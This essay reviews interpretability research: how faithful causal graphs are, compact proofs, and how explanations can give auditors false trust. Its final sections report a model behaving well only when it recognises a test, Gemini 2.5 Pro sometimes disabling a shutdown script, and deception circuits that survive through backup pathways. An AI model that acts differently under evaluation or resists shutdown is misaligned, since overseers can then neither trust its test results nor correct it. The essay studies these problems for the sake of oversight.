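Counterfactual simulation can show that a familiar mechanism has probably failed, but not what the model does instead. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss the related problem of how to describe a network that almost always follows a graph. They imagine a network that fits the three-gate graph except on one input, where a pair that doesn't match puts the network into its usual state for a matching pair, and it gives the wrong answer. Adding this exception to the graph's rules would make the graph fit the network perfectly.

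They tentatively offer reasons to keep the original, simpler graph anyway. With that graph, we can say that the network answered incorrectly because it misrepresented the pair as matching. With the exact graph, the network's state follows the rule, so nothing has gone wrong inside it. Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. If a state's content comes from its causal role, a graph that builds every error into that role leaves no room for misrepresentation. The simpler graph may also make better predictions, and if a larger system around the network corrects such errors, that is some reason to treat the simpler graph as the standard.

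One objection is that someone may want to understand the errors themselves. If we draw the hand-built network's four inputs at random between 0 and 1, the three-gate graph wrongly predicts the network's answer about 0.7 percent of the time. Saying that the network misrepresents the second pair as matching on 1, 0, 0.001, 0 describes one mistake but doesn't help us find the next. We can use the size graph to identify every such input in advance, because the network makes this mistake whenever the difference within one pair is less than 1/199 of the difference within the other.

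The 1/199 rule in the size graph covers infinitely many cases, whereas an exception for a single input makes a graph longer without predicting anything new. I therefore think the argument for the slightly inaccurate graph works when the errors are scattered, but not when a short rule would predict them. Many errors in real networks follow a pattern. For example, when Gemma-2-2B-Instruct looked up statements in a list, the proposed graph failed mostly for statements in the middle.

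A claim of misrepresentation also needs an independent standard for what the network is supposed to do. Without one, a researcher could blame every failed prediction on the network instead of the graph. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against a similar mistake when they objected to scoring explanations against answers people consider correct.

### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to make such comparisons systematic by listing explanatory virtues, which they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They draw the list from four traditions in the philosophy of science and define most of the virtues mathematically. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that were not available when the researcher devised the explanation. An explanation must also be falsifiable and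 free of contradictions, and it is better if it appeals to general laws.

Co-explanation measures how well an explanation connects separate observations:

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{P(x_1\mid E)\cdots P(x_n\mid E)}$$

Suppose a graph gives each of two swaps a 50 percent chance of changing the answer, but implies that both will have the same result because they involve the same node. The graph then gives a 50 percent chance that both swaps change the answer, while two independent guesses would give 25 percent. If both swaps do change the answer, the ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is one bit.

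An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

$$\mathrm{hv}(E) = \log P(x\mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures how complex the explanation is. This gives a way to decide when to add exceptions to a graph. A graph that makes only definite predictions would have an accuracy of zero after one failure, so suppose we allow each prediction a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Each failure then costs about 6.6 bits. Picking out one input among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so an exception for a single failure isn't worth its length. But a rule that accounted for ten failures would save about 66 bits, so it would be worth adding if we could state it in fewer.

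Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They rate circuits highly for accuracy and falsifiability but poorly for fruitfulness, co-explanation and general laws. Researchers usually study one task at a time and don't favor explanations that share parts. Induction heads are an exception, because models reuse them for many tasks.

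These ratings are judgments about methods, not measurements of particular graphs, and the framework has no fixed rule for trading one virtue against another. It also leaves open how to measure simplicity. Possible measures include the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these can rank explanations differently.

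Simplicity may not be a sign of truth. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, distinguishes how explanations relate to reality from how they relate to the people who use them. Simplicity clearly matters for the second. But for the hand-built network, the simpler graph is the one that fails on most kinds of number, so its simplicity makes it convenient to use but isn't evidence that it is right.

### Scoring an explanation by the length of a proof

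Ayonrinde and Jaburi single out compact proofs as promising because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how well it performs without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tries this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block.

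The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, and it copies what it attends to. This account is reliable except when all four numbers are below about 7, which happens in roughly 0.01 percent of cases. To turn it into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. The programs use the worst possible effect on accuracy for anything the account leaves unexplained.

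| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Also approximate attention as depending mainly on size | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |

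The first shortcut relies on how attention combines its inputs: if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. The later shortcuts use more of the account but lower the guaranteed accuracy much more. Among proofs of similar length, networks that fitted the account more closely had better guarantees, so the guarantee partly reflects how faithful the account is.

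Proof length also penalizes explanations that list the result for every input, which accuracy alone would favor. Researchers had described neurons this way in networks that add numbers as on a clock face. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that such a list reproduces the neurons' behavior without compressing it.

The method has also helped researchers compare rival explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied small networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. It concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experiments and concluded instead that the neurons sort the reorderings into subsets called cosets.

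Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier accounts described real properties of the neurons but didn't explain how the neurons work together. They proposed a fuller account and tested it with a program that uses it to build an idealized network, then compares that network with the real one. Suppose the idealized network scores the right answer 10 points above every other answer. If the real network's lead can be at most 6 points smaller, the real network must also be right. If its lead could be 12 points smaller, the program counts the input as a failure, even though the real network may well answer correctly.

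On 100 networks, running every input took 2.2 seconds on average and the new proof took 0.75 seconds. The new proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks and close to nothing for about half. Many of the networks where it failed departed from the account in ways the researchers could identify. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, and the matrix account did not explain the crucial multiplication step.

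By contrast, interventions had not settled whether the coset account was correct. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that were said to support it on a network it couldn't describe, and the results seemed to support it there too. They conclude that a good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is weak evidence against it, because a better proof might give a stronger guarantee.

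A compact proof measures how well an explanation accounts for a network's success, so it requires a formal definition of success. Such a definition exists for finding the largest number but not for giving good advice. A proof that a network is right 95 percent of the time can also leave the other 5 percent completely unexplained.

Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the proofs with crosscoders, which describe many layers of a network with one shared set of features. The guarantees are still worthless for a whole model, though not for a single MLP layer. The difficulty is that features interact when several affect the same neuron. Penalizing these interactions during training helped. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token, one crosscoder trained with the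 penalty retained 63 percent of its performance, compared with 10 percent without it. With a stronger penalty, however, the complete set of features reproduced the layer only half as well.

### Behavior without a short description

Cleverer proofs may not be enough to overcome these difficulties. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone could compress what a trained network does into something people can grasp. The work on compact proofs is some of the best evidence for that view, because the obstacle appears even in a one-layer network with a trivial task.

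By my count, the transformers that find the largest of four numbers each have 8,320 weights. The most detailed explanations still left about 4,000 numbers to be looked up in the proof. The comparison is rough because each of those numbers combines the effects of many weights, but the compression is modest for a network that Gross and colleagues understood unusually well.

Gross and colleagues attribute much of the problem to noise with no apparent structure. Suppose that 100 unexplained parts of a network each raise or lower a score by 1. If their directions are random, they typically change the score by about 10 in total, but in the worst case they change it by 100. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it can rule it out. When they approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee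 became worthless. The only way they found to show that the errors stayed small was to multiply out the matrices, which defeats the purpose of a short proof.

They speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. They cite research on networks with random weights, where errors can stay small without a mechanism learned in training to control them. This doesn't prove that a short reason never exists, and several of the group networks seemed inexplicable until researchers found how they differed from the rest.

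One response is to give up certainty and argue from the typical effects of errors, which Gross and colleagues suggest for future work. Another is to ask less of the explanation. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a short and largely faithful description of what these transformers do. It can be used to answer most what-if questions about their outputs, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on the numbers' positions left average accuracy at 99.9 percent. There may be no short description of why everything else in the network does so little harm.

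## Do readable graphs give overseers false confidence?

"Attend to the largest number and copy it" is an accurate and memorable description of part of what those small transformers do. An auditor or safety team member may have to decide how much to rely on a description like this, and it could mislead them even if nobody made a mistake in producing it. They may find it so convincing that they stop looking for errors, or they may draw a conclusion that a correct description still doesn't support. Experiments with people can show how common overconfidence is. Which conclusions a correct graph supports is a question of logic, and it matters just as much for readers who are never overconfident.

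### Experiments on explanations and trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people notice when a language model is wrong. High school graduates each saw eight science and mathematics problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong.

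Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
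|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The clearest effect in Palod and colleagues' study is that traces and one-sided arguments helped people accept right answers, with no detectable effect on how well people caught wrong ones. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that both make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. False trust, shown in the last column, was highest for people who saw no explanation, which the paper attributes to participants' limited knowledge. Only the group shown a one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than the group shown no explanation. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, that four-point difference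 could easily be chance, and so could the seven-point improvement from seeing both sides.

Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes 83.0 percent of the time for the one-sided argument, which a different model wrote after the fact, but only 56.5 percent of the time for R1's actual trace. They accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 percent when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8 percent, compared with 66.7 percent). Their sense of understanding therefore did not reliably indicate where an explanation came from or whether the answer was right.

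Older studies found similar problems with other kinds of explanation. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) looked at how data scientists use two tools. One, SHAP, scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. The other builds models that add up a separate contribution from each input, so that a person can plot these contributions. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the data scientists tended to trust these tools too much. Palod and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right.

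*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people respond to deliberately flawed chains of reasoning. People who noticed the flaw trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as if there had been no flaw. Missing steps were the hardest flaw to detect. This may be the most worrying result for readers of graphs, because a small graph leaves out nearly everything the network does.

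### Studies that come closer to graphs

All these experiments concern written explanations or scores for inputs. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how reading a circuit or an attribution graph affects people's trust in a model. Two studies come closest.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) concerns concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of readable concepts and then compute an answer from them, much like a graph with named nodes in the middle. The concepts determine the answer by design, so the explanation is faithful in that respect. Yet experts who saw the concepts agreed with the model 81 percent of the time, while the model was right only 70 percent of the time. They must therefore have agreed with a wrong prediction in at least 11 percent of all cases, which is more than a third of the model's errors.

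A second group of experts could also change the concepts and see how the prediction changed. They agreed with the model's initial predictions 66 percent of the time and were more accurate overall than the first group. Being able to change the concepts may therefore keep people from trusting a model too much. But both groups saw concepts, so this comparison doesn't show that the concepts caused the excess agreement. In a separate study of lay people, seeing the concepts increased both agreement and accuracy.

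In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write the standing instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Some saw a chart of traits such as empathy and toxicity, computed from the model's activations. The chart increased people's trust but didn't change how often they revised their instructions.

The scores behind this chart varied widely in reliability. To check them, Karny and colleagues generated instructions that called for each trait at five strengths. The requested strength accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but only 34 percent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The chart drew all the traits in the same style, so users could not see that one score was much less reliable than another. Attribution graphs can mislead users in the same way when a well-tested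 node and a guess have equally neat labels.

### Where human judgment enters a graph

Researchers make many decisions between running a network and publishing a readable graph of it, and each one can make the graph more convincing without making it more accurate. *ADAG* (2026) points out that even after researchers have found and verified a circuit, much work remains before anyone can read it.

The first decision is which prompt to use. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) generated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model rate how interesting the graphs were, looked at the ten it selected, and presented two. This is a sensible way to look for new hypotheses, and they describe it openly. But a reader who saw only those two graphs would overestimate how often a graph reveals something striking.

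Next, someone has to group the features. This takes one to two hours per graph by hand, so Patel and colleagues had a language model do it and compared its groupings with 15 graphs that people had annotated. To score a grouping, they gave another language model the description of a group and ten texts, and asked which five activated the group's features.

| Who grouped the features | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph | Texts identified correctly |
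|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 6.6 | 81.8% |
| Language model, given the top 100 features | 49 | 7.1 | 82.1% |
| Language model, given all features | 208 | 8.3 | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 54.7% |

Patel and colleagues found, as they had hoped, that the automatic groups were as easy to interpret as the human ones. The table also shows that quite different groupings of the same graphs can score almost equally well. A good score means that the label suits the features in the group, but not that the grouping is the right way to divide up the computation.

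The language model that chose the groups and their names also saw the prompt and the network's three most likely answers. This context helps it find relevant names, but may also bias it toward finding what a plausible explanation would require. For example, any annotator who sees Dallas in the prompt and Austin as the answer will look for Texas. The evidence supported the label in this case. Patel and colleagues found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, and suppressing that group made the right answer less likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

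Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, note that researchers often don't check automatic labels by intervening. They tested their own labels with 44,596 swaps, and the labeled groups did better than both random groups and groups with similar influence. Tests like this support a label independently of how sensible it sounds.

People can also disagree about what the same results mean. For *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators independently sorted attribution results for language-model failures into three categories. They agreed on 15 of the first 21 cases. After they discussed the definitions, agreement rose to 88.2 percent, but annotators who share definitions can still both be wrong.

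Finally, someone describes the graph in words. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5 percent of cases, the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supported. For example, researchers might show that ablating some heads reduces performance and then write about "the circuit", which implies that there is only one. Joshi and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. Coding conventional phrases more leniently lowers the figure to 47 percent, and the seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately. The figure is relevant to oversight because it concerns what a policymaker might conclude from skimming an abstract, even if every author meant something more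 modest.

Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models used to turn technical results into ordinary prose can leave out or invent causal claims, even when the original explanation was faithful.

### What a correct graph supports

Suppose that none of this went wrong and that interventions on the network confirmed every arrow. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing a request to show how far different kinds of evidence reach:

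- If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, then information about refusal is available in that layer. The model may not use it.
- If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal on the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may affect it too, and the result may not hold for new prompts.
- If a particular change would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it actually answered, then that is true of this one run.

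These are all claims that something is present, but an overseer usually wants to know that something is absent, such as a mechanism for deceiving users. One confirmed case is enough to show that a mechanism contributed to an output, but to show that no harmful mechanism exists, researchers would have to rule it out for every input and every part of the network. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computation and reports that the model has no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70 percent. They recommend a narrower report, for example that the team found no such circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10 percent of attribution scores.

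The inputs alone are a serious obstacle. Suppose a harmful mechanism is active on a share $p$ of prompts. The chance that $n$ random prompts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. If researchers find nothing in $n$ prompts, they can be 95 percent confident only that

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean graphs, the mechanism could still be active on up to one prompt in 1,000. If the model answered a million prompts a day, the mechanism could be active on up to 1,000 of them. Annotating 3,000 graphs by hand would take 3,000 to 6,000 hours, though Patel and colleagues' program could do it for about $1,800, at 60 cents each. The one-in-1,000 limit also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, and that every graph would show the mechanism if it were active.

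That second assumption is doubtful for attribution graphs, which can leave much of a computation unexplained, especially on unusual prompts like the scrambled request for malware. A harmful mechanism might need only a small fraction of the unexplained computation. Barez and colleagues argue that, because these graphs describe a replacement model, an unsuccessful search shows only that the mechanism wasn't found in the replacement.

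Alternative pathways can mislead researchers even after they find and remove a harmful mechanism. If the behavior disappears from their tests, they may report that the model can no longer produce it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that a deception circuit is completely gone, when a backup pathway has in fact emerged. GPT-2 small's backup name movers show that this worry is realistic.

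The compact proofs for small transformers supported claims of absence because they accounted for every possible input and for whatever the explanation left out, but nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

### A circuit that leaves out the mistakes

The best-known circuit in the field is for a task in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) returned to this task in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They separated the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and counted how often a circuit chose the same name as the model.

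The original 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. For three circuits found by automatic methods, the figures were at least 97 percent and 11 to 42 percent. There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that disagrees with a wrong answer must be giving the right one. Anyone who used the 26-head circuit to predict the model would therefore expect a correct answer in about 85 percent of the cases where the model makes a mistake.

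An ordinary average would hide this problem because the model is rarely wrong. It made 225 mistakes in one set of 26,000 prompts. At that rate, agreement of 99.5 percent on right answers and 15.2 percent on wrong ones averages to 98.8 percent overall.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that would make the circuit repeat the model's mistakes if restored at particular positions in the sentence. On new prompts, adding 63 such combinations of head and position raised the number of mistakes the circuit reproduced from 32 of 225 (14.2 percent) to 169 (75.1 percent). Agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 points. Similar random additions did less well, as did simply shifting the circuit's scores toward the wrong name.

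In one sentence, the restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition and name mover heads, and the circuit's answer changed from "Sara" to the model's actual answer, "Courtney". In another, they changed the answer to "Vanessa" by changing how the name movers responded to "Katie". So the account of how GPT-2 small finds the right name can be correct and still omit influences that sometimes override that mechanism. On most prompts those influences don't change the answer, so tests on typical prompts give little reason to include them.

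Some of the gap arises because models often make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal scores, so any small difference between circuit and model can change the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with right answers where the scores were equally close. The gap remained for the names task but shrank in several others. On one set of science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0 to 46.7 percent in this comparison, below the 54.9 percent for mistakes. One circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced mistakes slightly more often than right answers even without this correction. So a circuit that explains a model's right answers may also explain its mistakes, but researchers need to check.

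Zhang and colleagues repaired the circuit by searching for missing heads, starting from mistakes they already knew about. This is also a warning for overseers, because if a model's harmful behavior had never appeared in testing, nobody would have the examples needed to look for the missing route.

### Evidence for and against safety

Anthropic's researchers, like Patel and colleagues, treat attribution graphs as hypotheses to check on the original model. This is a good rule for claims about what contributed to an output, but a graph that only suggests what to test provides no assurance about mechanisms it leaves out.

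Interpretability had a different role in an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presents as an example for future work to follow. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

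This experiment used a single direction, not a graph, and it cast doubt on a reassuring result. Casting doubt is much easier for interpretability than providing reassurance, because one demonstration that good behavior depends on recognizing a test is enough to show that the test can't be trusted on its own. The experiment doesn't show that 8 percent is the true rate in normal use, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and may have affected the model in other ways.

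### Pragmatic or ambitious interpretability?

Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and the post announced that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behavior that now matters most, that of large models acting in complicated environments over long chains of reasoning. The team now starts with a proxy task, a problem with a measurable result that should indicate progress towards a safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

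*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and changing its prompt, without needing to look inside the network. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. When the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

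The team had also predicted that classifiers built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary ones, but this was mostly false. Proxy tasks are a useful defense against overconfidence because an appealing explanation gets no credit unless it helps someone do something. But success on a proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

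Nanda's standard for success is correspondingly modest. According to the introduction to Wiblin's July 2025 interview with him, detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, that would catch about 81 percent of concept uses. This might be enough to notice something a model does often, but it would be poor evidence that a model never does something, especially if the detector misses the same concepts every time.

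*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team in a personal capacity, defends the older goal of full understanding. It compares current methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. People who understand why a safety method works are also more likely to foresee when it will stop working, which matters if future systems are very different from today's. This is a strong argument for the research, but it doesn't make present graphs more trustworthy. The author admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

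One commenter on the post doubts that the goal is attainable. Answering even one question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, and models contain too much detail for that. The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because networks contain components that compensate for one another or work against the main mechanism. Like Nanda's team, the commenter still wants ambitious research to continue, and they disagree mostly about how much effort it deserves. Neither position gives overseers a reason to treat today's graphs as proof of safety.

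In their review, Barez and colleagues expect internal analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioral tests miss. But they advise using it as one safeguard among several, not as sufficient evidence by itself. They list behavioral tests, probes and automated audits by language models as the promising methods for auditing models before release. They mention circuit discovery for other purposes, such as monitoring a model in use and checking whether its stated reasoning matches its computation. They also report that some newer tools for reading activations have so far shown no clear benefit for AI agents that investigate other models.
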